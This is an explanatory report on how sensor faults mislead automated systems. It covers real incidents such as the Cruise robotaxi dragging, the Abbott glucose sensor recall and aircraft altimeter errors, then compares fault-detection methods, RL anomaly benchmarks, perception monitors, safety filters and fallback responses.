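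Developers may program a driverless car to pull over after a collision because stopping in traffic is dangerous. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m), according to notes by Luu on an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

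Cruise told NHTSA in a recall notice that after a car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path, its collision detection software could make the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was. The initial decision to move was an error in interpreting the collision, and in the notice Cruise does not attribute it to a broken sensor.

The car that dragged the woman was programmed to travel up to 100 feet (30 m) in search of a place to stop, according to a passage from the commissioned report in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was*. It stopped much sooner because a diagnostic program detected that one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others and wrongly reported a failed wheel-speed sensor. The wheel really was turning at a different speed, because it was spinning on top of the woman's leg.

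The airliners' computers accepted a false reading as true, whereas the taxi's diagnostic program made the opposite error and classified a true sign of harm as a fault. The mistake helped in this case because the car was programmed to stop when a sensor failed. It might have continued if the software had instead ignored that wheel and relied on the other three. Software that discards unusual readings needs to allow for the possibility that a person has been hurt.

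### False glucose readings

The largest number of reported injuries comes from Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus, small sensors that people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar. Some gave readings that were too low. *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration, reports that Abbott had linked 860 serious injuries and seven deaths to the problem by 7 January 2026.

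The notice describes harm that occurs when a person, rather than a machine, acts on a false low reading. The person may eat too many carbohydrates, or skip or delay an insulin dose, and their blood sugar then rises to a dangerous level.

An automated insulin pump adjusts the dose according to the sensor without the patient's involvement, so a false low reading could make it withhold insulin that the patient needs. The mechanism is the same as in the braking example. The 860 injuries and seven deaths show how dangerous a persistent bias can be when the reading looks plausible and the person has little reason to check it, but they do not measure harm from automated dosing.

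The figures also changed as more reports came in. On 14 November 2025, the total was 736 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to a copy of the first notice, the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*. Eight weeks later, 124 more injuries had been reported, but no more deaths. The increase doesn't show whether the sensors were still injuring people at the same rate, because publicity may have prompted patients to report earlier injuries. According to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*, the problem affected about 3 million sensors, but only about 60 of the first 700 or so injuries, and none of the deaths, occurred in the United States. The difference between countries could come from where Abbott sold the sensors, how people used them or how carefully each country collects reports.

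### Why accident records rarely give a rate

A good investigation can establish that a false reading led to an action and then to harm, but it is usually less successful at explaining the false reading. Neither the Dutch nor the Australian investigators found the root cause of the false readings they studied, and the American and Ethiopian authorities disagree about the angle-of-attack sensor. Designers therefore have reason to make automation tolerate wrong readings from unknown causes as well as the failures that engineers have already explained.

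"Sensor accidents" are also hard to count because an accident can have several causes. Both the false height reading and the late response to the falling speed were necessary for the Turkish Airlines crash to happen as it did, so two statisticians could reasonably classify it differently.

An accident report starts from a crash, so even when it identifies a clear cause, it usually cannot show how often the same fault occurs harmlessly. The investigation of the Turkish aircraft is a rare exception, because investigators could examine ten months of its routine flight data. They found 148 wrong radio height readings in 1,143 flights. If no flight had more than one, about one flight in eight was affected, and all of them landed safely until the last day.

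Pilots had reported few of those errors. Some wrong heights were above 2,500 feet, which the display does not show. Other errors had no noticeable effect, or disappeared before anyone could reproduce them on the ground. For that reason, the crews in the two similar incidents on 23 and 24 February did not record them. None of the 550 reports that cockpit crews sent to Turkish Airlines' safety department in 2008 mentioned a radio altimeter problem.

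Boeing could judge the risk only from the information it received. It estimated that in 2008, across all aircraft of this generation, there were 456 cases in which one altimeter gave a wrong height without a warning. The crashed aircraft alone had nearly a third as many wrong heights in ten months. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, and this aircraft may have been unusually bad. But the Dutch Safety Board found that at other airlines too, flight data contained several times as many errors as pilots had reported.

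The Qantas investigation had better data for estimating a rate, because airlines record flight hours. The A330 and its sister model, the A340, had flown more than 28 million hours with only one known dive of this kind. With a single event, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one dive in 5 million flight hours to one in 1.1 billion. The spikes had occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, and only one of those cases ended in a dive. These figures describe one model of sensor unit and one piece of software, so they can't be applied to a lidar or a delivery robot.

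Crash records for driverless cars often lack the total distance driven. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organization that insurers fund, presents its study of these cars in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but they don't have to report how many miles their cars drive or whether a human was driving. Only Waymo provided its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a crash rate for any other company.

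The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate crash reports, then discarded about a quarter of the remaining crashes because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024. They estimated that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of these to the police. They needed this estimate because companies had to report even a scraped underside until the rules changed in 2025, whereas human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported.

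After these corrections, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 comparable crashes in about 50 million miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. This was 68 per cent below the rate for human drivers in the same places, and the rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The difference for all crashes ranged from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. This is good evidence that these cars crashed less often than people did, even with their sensor errors included. The figures do not show how many of the 64 crashes began with a wrong reading, or how many wrong readings the cars handled without a crash.

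Companies also control much of the evidence. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's internal data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of FSD crashes during part of the period it examined. According to Luu's notes, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 employees knew by the morning after the San Francisco crash that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise acknowledges that California suspended its driverless permits partly because the state believed the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting that day. Later outside investigations thoroughly examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, but recommendations on safety engineering were outside their scope (Koopman, 2024).

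Calculating a usable rate of sensor faults would require a record of every journey, including uneventful ones, with the raw readings and an independent measurement to compare them with. The Turkish aircraft had such a record for its radio height, because it carried two altimeters and a recorder that ran on every flight. Before the crash, the airline did not use those recordings as a primary source for maintenance.

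## Tests of detecting faults and limiting their harm

The software on the Turkish aircraft could not compare its two altimeters in flight, although the difference would have revealed the false height. Researchers have tested many ways to detect a wrong reading while an agent is running, and several ways to prevent such a reading from leading to injury. An alarm protects people only if it leads to a safer action in time, and one that sounds too often can also cause harm.

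### Residual tests and their false alarms

A residual test raises an alarm when the gap between the predicted and received readings, called the residual, is too large. The delivery vehicle covers 1 m between its lidar's readings, so after a reading of 25 m, the next should be 24 m. If it is 24.1 m, the residual of 0.1 m is probably noise, but a reading of 27 m leaves a residual of 3 m, which means something is wrong.

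Engineers often set the limit at three standard deviations. If healthy residuals follow a bell curve, 0.27 per cent of them fall outside it. At ten readings a second, the number of false alarms is

10 × 3,600 × 0.0027 = 97 an hour

If a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, only about one alarm in 97,000 is genuine. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) warns that false alarms lead to "alert fatigue", in which people stop responding.

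Requiring three residuals in a row outside the limit almost removes the false alarms. If the errors are independent, the rate falls to 36,000 × 0.0027³ per hour, or about one every 1,400 hours. But three readings take 0.3 seconds, in which the vehicle covers 3 m, its whole safety margin. The rule is also much slower to detect small faults. The table gives average detection times for a fault that shifts every residual by the same amount.

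| Shift in the residual | Alarm on one reading | Alarm on three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | Every 37 seconds | Every 1,400 hours |
| 2 standard deviations | After 0.6 seconds | After 30 seconds |
| 3 standard deviations | After 0.2 seconds | After 1.4 seconds |
| 5 standard deviations | After 0.1 seconds | After 0.3 seconds |

The three-in-a-row rule also misses a constant bias that appears suddenly, because, as in the braking example, only the first residual is large.

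### Correlated noise and slow drift

Real errors are often correlated. On rough ground, for example, a vehicle may pitch for half a second and disturb several readings in a row. Suppose that after one residual crosses the limit, the next crosses it with probability 0.7. Residuals still cross the limit 97 times an hour, but in about 29 runs, about 14 of them lasting three or more readings. The rule then gives 14 false alarms an hour instead of one in two months.

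Slow drift causes the opposite problem, a real fault with no alarm. Suppose the residual has a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the limit is 30 cm, and warming electronics add 1 cm to the measured distance with every reading. The previous reading already contains the earlier drift, so the residual shifts by only 1 cm. After 40 seconds the lidar overstates the distance by 4 m, enough to cause the collision in the braking example, but the alarm rate has risen only from 97 to 102 an hour.

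Adding up small residuals can reveal a drift that no single one shows. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total

*g* = max(0, previous *g* + *e* − *k*)

where *e* is the residual and *k* is a small allowance that keeps noise from building up. The alarm sounds when *g* passes a threshold. With an allowance of 0.5 cm and a threshold that gives one false alarm an hour, a standard approximation puts the average delay for this drift at about 85 seconds. By then the lidar reads 8.5 m too far. A lower threshold that gives a false alarm every 37 seconds shortens the delay to about 14 seconds.

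### Benchmarks for learning agents

To compare detectors, researchers record runs of a simulated agent in which a fault begins at a known moment. They usually measure accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty step a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and one that separates the two perfectly scores 1. AUROC combines results across all alarm thresholds, so it doesn't show how late or how often the alarm would sound at any particular threshold.

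*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) presents an early benchmark with seven simulated tasks, including a cart-pole, a lunar lander and four walking or running robots. "Out of distribution" means unlike the agent's training. The benchmark includes four sensor faults (random noise, a reading stuck at zero, a reading multiplied by a constant, and drift) and four changes to the dynamics (wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity, and altered body parts or motor power). The agent acts on the faulty readings, as it would in a real machine. Danesh and Fern avoided faults that would make the agent crash or fall at once, because those are trivial to detect.

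Their detectors predict future readings from past ones and pass the prediction errors to a CUSUM test. AUROC, averaged over four prediction models, was 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the task, and 0.77 to 0.83 for changed dynamics. Alarms came after 5 to 6.5 steps for sensor faults and 5 to 7.5 for changed dynamics. Changed dynamics tended to reduce the agent's reward more than sensor faults did, so the detectors were worse at finding the more damaging problems.

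False alarms occurred on 9 to 18 per cent of normal steps, which Danesh and Fern consider far too many for practical use. At ten steps a second, a 10 per cent rate means about one false alarm every second. These high rates also make the short detection delays less impressive. On the cart-pole, where the false-alarm rate was 18 per cent, independent random alarms at that rate would follow a fault after about 5.6 steps on average, whereas the detectors took 6.5 steps or more.

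Prediction-error detectors have trouble detecting drift. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) trained five neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Their detector draws 200 predictions from each network and uses the error of the closest one as its anomaly score. On Danesh and Fern's sensor faults, its detection score was at least 0.99 for random noise in every task, but only 0.57 to 0.87 for drift in six of the seven tasks. Danesh and Fern found that predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead helped with drift because the error has time to grow, but this delays the alarm by at least that many steps.

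The size of the drift may have differed between the two studies. On the running robot HalfCheetah, the drift reduced the reward from 2,821 to 2,002 in Danesh and Fern's runs, but only from 2,824 to 2,807 in the runs by Haider and colleagues, who could not reproduce the earlier results.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) tested correlated noise, which a smudge on a lens can cause. The agents learned with independent noise. At a random moment, each error began to depend on an earlier one, while the size of the noise stayed the same. When the noise in the readings changed in this way, Haider and colleagues' detector did little better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.59.

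Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, calculates hundreds of statistics for the last ten readings together and scores how easily that window can be separated from normal ones. On the cart-pole, its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.93, and a version with a CUSUM test raised the alarm after 13 to 23 steps, compared with 79 to 199 for the prediction-error detector with the same kind of test. The researchers set both to give a false alarm in 1 per cent of fault-free runs, or roughly two an hour at ten steps a second. On Reacher, a robot arm, DEXTER's delay ranged from 12 to 197 steps. The prediction-error detector detected severe changes in the cart-pole's dynamics much faster, in 1 to 3 steps compared with DEXTER's 50 to 200.

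A much simpler detector works about as well on correlated noise. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) replaces DEXTER's hundreds of statistics with two: the average of the last ten readings and a measure of how much the latest one resembles the others. Its average AUROC for correlated sensor noise was 0.90 on the cart-pole and 0.81 on the robot arm, compared with 0.88 and 0.73 for DEXTER. Training took about 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes.

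Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlation it never measures. The average probably explains much of it. Ten independent errors largely cancel, so their average scatters by only 32 per cent as much as a single error. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.95, the average of ten scatters by 92 per cent as much. A detector calibrated to the average's normal scatter can therefore detect the change. The AUROC scores alone don't show how many steps this takes.

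### Which faults the detectors still miss

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine faults. The first five faults in the table affect the readings, and the last four affect the lander or its controls. Each row shows the detector with the highest AUROC for that fault. The delay is counted in steps, and 334 means the alarm never sounded. The last column is the share of normal steps that would set off an alarm if the alarm threshold were low enough to catch 95 per cent of faulty steps.

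| Fault | AUROC | Delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Missing values | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0 | 0% |
| Sudden shift with more scatter | 0.997 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 323 | 85% |
| Stuck control | 0.919 | 45 | 51% |
| All movements too large | 0.927 | 297 | 17% |
| Movements too large after one action | 0.636 | 334 | 88% |
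| Movements gradually becoming too large | 0.869 | 326 | 49% |

Four of the five sensor faults were almost perfectly detectable. The exception was delayed readings, because each one is a normal reading from a few steps earlier. One detector raised the alarm after 73 steps on average, but its AUROC for this fault was 0.53, so it barely distinguished delayed readings from normal ones.

The long delays for changed dynamics come partly from the alarm limit. The detector in those rows raised an alarm only if a score exceeded the highest score in a set of normal runs. Many faulty steps scored higher than normal steps at the same point in the run but did not reach that limit. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still raise the alarm too late to be useful.

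Mittag and colleagues applied faults in the lander and its controls during flight, but added the sensor faults to recordings afterward. The policy therefore never acted on the false readings, so the tests leave out any strange movement a sensor fault would have caused, which might have helped to reveal the fault.

In all these benchmarks, sudden and large sensor faults were easier to detect than changes in the dynamics, probably because a sensor fault changes the reading by its full amount, while weaker motors change it only through the agent's movement. The comparison still depends on how large each change is. Mittag and colleagues' detector scored 0.927 when the lander's movements were much too large, but 0.608 when the same fault was mild. Haider and colleagues' detector scored 0.85 to 0.96 for severe changes in dynamics and close to 0.5 for changes of 1 per cent.

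Neither Danesh and Fern nor Mittag and colleagues tested a plain constant offset or a reading frozen at its last plausible value. Each of these faults caused a collision in the braking example, and neither makes the readings look unusual for long.

### Is sensor noise too easy a test?

Müller and colleagues object that the faults usually tested are too simple. Noise is easy to simulate, developers can train a policy to withstand it, and detecting it "might not even be worthwhile". They prefer tests with problems that developers can't specify beforehand, such as road workers or unfamiliar signs in a changing environment. Sensor drift is an exception because it changes over time, which they consider a central challenge.

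Haider and colleagues argue that sensor noise is too narrow a test. They say that classical methods for detecting it already work for reinforcement learning agents, and that "out of distribution" should mean a severe change in the dynamics, or how the world responds to actions. Both groups describe Danesh and Fern's benchmark as only adding noise to the readings, although half of its faults change the dynamics.

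The near-perfect scores for sudden noise support the objection, since another score of 0.99 on such faults is little evidence that a new detector is better. But in the same benchmarks, drift, correlated noise and delay, all ordinary sensor faults, are still difficult to detect. Training a policy to withstand noise isn't a complete solution either, because the methods of Zhang and Liu protect only against errors up to an assumed size.

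Haider and colleagues regard some missed faults as tolerable because they barely reduce the agent's reward. This argument is weak when people are nearby, since a cart that fails to detect people may stop less often and so receive more reward. The researchers acknowledge that the world can change drastically without affecting the reward, but they leave such cases out. Simple faults are also worth testing because they cause real accidents, such as the one near Schiphol, where the fault was a single wrong height value.

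Müller and colleagues also describe a conflict between robustness and detection. A policy that learns to ignore everything irrelevant to its task may perform well in unfamiliar conditions while hiding the signs that something has changed. They suggest combining a robust policy with a detector that still reports the change.

### Telling a broken sensor from a changed world

A residual shows that the prediction and the reading disagree, but not which one is wrong. In the braking example, weak brakes and a changing lidar error could produce identical readings, so more accurate arithmetic can't distinguish them.

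A second sensor adds a second residual. If a radar measures the same distance, the two residuals form a pattern.

| Cause | Lidar and prediction | Radar and prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar fault | Disagree | Agree |
| Radar fault | Agree | Disagree |
| Weak brakes | Disagree | Disagree by the same amount |
| Same error in both sensors | Disagree | Disagree by the same amount |

The last two rows are identical, so two sensors can't distinguish a changed world from an error they share, but a test action sometimes can. Tapping the brakes for 0.2 seconds should reduce the vehicle's speed by 1 m/s, and brakes at 70 per cent strength would reduce it by 0.7 m/s. The wheel-speed sensors can measure this without using either distance measurement. A warehouse cart can turn by 20 degrees to check for a smear on its scanner. A real gap between shelves stays where it is, while a blind patch caused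 by the smear turns with the cart. The test has to be safe, and a sudden tap on the brakes may not be if someone is driving close behind.

*Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems* (Natan, Stern and Kalech, 2026) formally defines the problem of diagnosing faults in reinforcement learning (RL) agents. The diagnosis program receives the policy, a simulator of normal behaviour and a series of observations. It scores how consistent the observations are with the policy and simulator, from 0 to 1, and looks for a cause when the score is at or below a set threshold. A diagnosis is a set of faults that would explain what happened. The program needs a model of each fault to explain how a part failed, since with only a model of healthy behaviour it can at best identify which part is abnormal.

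A single wrong outcome is enough to identify a failed action when outcomes are predictable, but when they are uncertain, it may be due to chance. Missing observations and intermittent faults also add possible explanations. With an intermittent fault, the program has to consider whether the fault was present at each step, which gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible histories for 20 steps.

The accompanying benchmark by Natan and colleagues covers seven simulated tasks, but all its faults replace the action that the policy chose with another, and none affect the sensors. A program that checks only for failed actions could wrongly attribute the effects of a frozen lidar to the motors.

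### Perception monitors and voting

A driving system can detect faults by comparing the outputs of its own programs. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) arranges such comparisons in a "diagnostic graph", which links each program and its output to tests of whether the outputs agree. One of the paper's methods looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests. Others calculate probabilities or train a neural network on the graph.

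Suppose the camera and radar detect a person but the lidar doesn't. One fault in the lidar would explain the disagreement, whereas a false detection would require matching faults in the camera and radar. The monitor therefore treats the lidar as faulty, and the car brakes.

Antonante and colleagues tested their fault monitors on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator with several realistic failures. In realistic scenarios, the monitors gave enough notice to stop the car before an accident, and they typically ran in less than 5 milliseconds. The researchers also proved that a system's redundancy limits how many faults a monitor can identify with certainty. In the classic theory they build on, in which computers test one another, identifying one faulty computer requires at least three computers, and identifying two requires at least five.

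Choosing the explanation with the fewest sensor faults works only if several sensors are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. In dense fog, the camera and lidar might both miss a person while the radar detects them. The explanation with the fewest faults is then a radar fault, so the monitor would reject the only correct sensor.

Two-of-three voting has the same weakness. If each sensor misses one person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, at least two sensors miss the same person about three times in a million encounters. Now suppose one encounter in 1,000 happens in fog so dense that each sensor has a 50 per cent chance of missing the person. The majority is then wrong in half of those encounters, which adds 500 misses per million. The vote now fails about 170 times as often as it would if all misses were independent, and about a third as often as a single sensor would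 in the same conditions.

The car could instead brake if any one of the three sensors detects a person. In the same example, that would reduce the misses to about 125 per million, but a false detection by any sensor would then stop the car. For distances, software can use the median, which is the middle of the three readings. If a biased lidar reads 15 m and two other sensors read 11 m and 11.2 m, the median is 11.2 m, while the average is 12.4 m. The median protects against one wrong reading of any size, as long as the software always uses it, and the A330 dived because its computers skipped the comparison for a single sample.

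### World models that reject surprising readings

Some agents contain a world model, a neural network that has learned to predict how their surroundings will develop. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use it to choose between sensors. Before each reading arrives, the model predicts the agent's next internal state. Afterwards, it calculates the state again. The difference is the "surprise". If surprise is unusually high, the agent looks for a set of sensors that reduces it and ignores the rest. The researchers randomly removed sensors during training so that the agent would learn to manage without them.

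An agent with surprise detection was tested in the CARLA driving simulator and in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with penalties for unsafe actions. The disturbances included random noise, glare, blocked views and delayed readings. As more sensors failed in CARLA, the ordinary agent's score often fell to nearly zero or below, while the score of the agent with surprise detection fell much less. Delayed readings still reduced the scores of all the agents.

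Zollicoffer and colleagues reject relying on duplicate sensors because duplicates would suffer the same failures. They instead use sensors that supply different kinds of data. However, at least one of these sensors worked normally in every multi-sensor test. Several of the sensors in CARLA are also overhead views of the road and surrounding vehicles, drawn by the simulator. A real car has no camera above the street and would have to build such a view from its own sensors, so a fault in those sensors could also spoil the overhead view.

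An agent with only one sensor can ignore it for a while and act on the world model's predictions. The researchers had the agent reject any image that the model reconstructed with an error more than five standard deviations above normal. This gave the highest scores of the methods tested on a four-lane road in CARLA. But the predictions gradually drift from reality, so the agent has to realign its internal state when it accepts an image again. A vehicle at 10 m/s that relied on predictions for 2 seconds would travel 20 m without using its sensor.

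The method treats surprising readings as wrong. A person who runs out from behind a parked van is surprising but real, and an agent that rejects the image may hit them. The method can also accept a faulty reading. The single-sensor test checks whether an image resembles the training images without comparing it with the images before it, so a frozen image of an empty street would pass.

The results also provide little evidence about injuries. The driving tests measured reward. Safety Gymnasium counts unsafe actions separately, but the researchers judged safety there by the ratio of score to that count. An agent that earned twice the score with twice as many collisions would have the same ratio.

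### Safety filters with room for measurement error

A safety filter checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces it if the result could be unsafe. It can allow for sensor errors by assuming the worst distance consistent with the reading. If *z* is the reading and ε is the largest error the designers allow for, the person may be as close as *z* − ε. The delivery vehicle would then be allowed to keep driving only while

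*z* − ε > 15 m

With ε = 4 m, the vehicle brakes at a reading of 19 m. If the lidar overestimates the distance by 4 m, the person is 15 m away and the vehicle stops 3 m short of them. If the lidar is accurate, the vehicle stops 7 m short. The filter works without detecting the bias, as does the larger margin in the braking example.

The guarantee fails if the error exceeds the allowance ε, and even ordinary noise has no absolute limit. If designers set ε at three standard deviations of bell-curve noise, 97 readings an hour fall outside it, about half of them on the dangerous side. Most would do no harm because the next reading corrects them. Covering the frozen lidar described earlier would take an allowance of 25 m, and the vehicle could then move only while the lidar read more than 40 m. A filter can increase ε by 1 m for every 0.1 seconds since the last good reading, but only if it can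 detect that the reading is old.

Larger allowances can also make a task impossible. The delivery drone that Senczyszyn and colleagues simulated had to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. A filter that allowed for a lidar error of 0.3 m would have to keep the measured distance at 0.55 m or more. To fly between two trees, the drone would then need a gap 1.1 m wider than itself instead of 0.5 m wider. The filter also has to predict correctly where each action will take the drone. Wind caused many of the drone's failures, so a filter that allowed only for lidar errors could approve an action that ended in a collision.

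### Stopping or handing over

After an alarm, the agent needs something safer to do. Haider and colleagues note that detection alone doesn't provide this, so a fallback is still needed, such as a human operator. Müller and colleagues also suggest switching to a more cautious policy, but warn against switching too often. They treat choosing a response as a separate problem that depends on the setting, and the benchmarks above do not test it.

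Stopping is the simplest response to a fault, but it requires enough distance and a safe place to stop. If the delivery vehicle brakes 0.3 seconds after its lidar fails, it travels 3 m before the alarm and 12 m while stopping, so braking protects only people who were more than 15 m away. At 30 m/s with the same brakes, a car would travel 117 m in total and then be stopped in a traffic lane. Pulling over requires the car to find a clear roadside, possibly with the sensor that has just failed, and it was the wrong response for the Cruise taxi with a pedestrian underneath. A drone has to hover or land instead of stopping, and both depend on sensors for height and position.

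Handing over control relies on a person being ready and having time to understand the problem. If a driver needs 5 seconds to take over, a car at 30 m/s travels 150 m in that time. The pilots near Schiphol had more than 5 seconds and still did not regain control of the aircraft. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, any warning came just before impact.

The fallback also determines how many false alarms are acceptable. Suppose a dangerous sensor fault occurs once in 1,000 hours and would cause a crash half the time. A perfect response would prevent 0.5 crashes per 1,000 hours. If each needless stop on a motorway had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, five false alarms an hour would cancel the benefit. The simple residual test, with 97 an hour, would cause about 19 times as many crashes as it prevented. In a warehouse, where a needless stop might only delay a box by a few seconds,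 the same test could be worth using.
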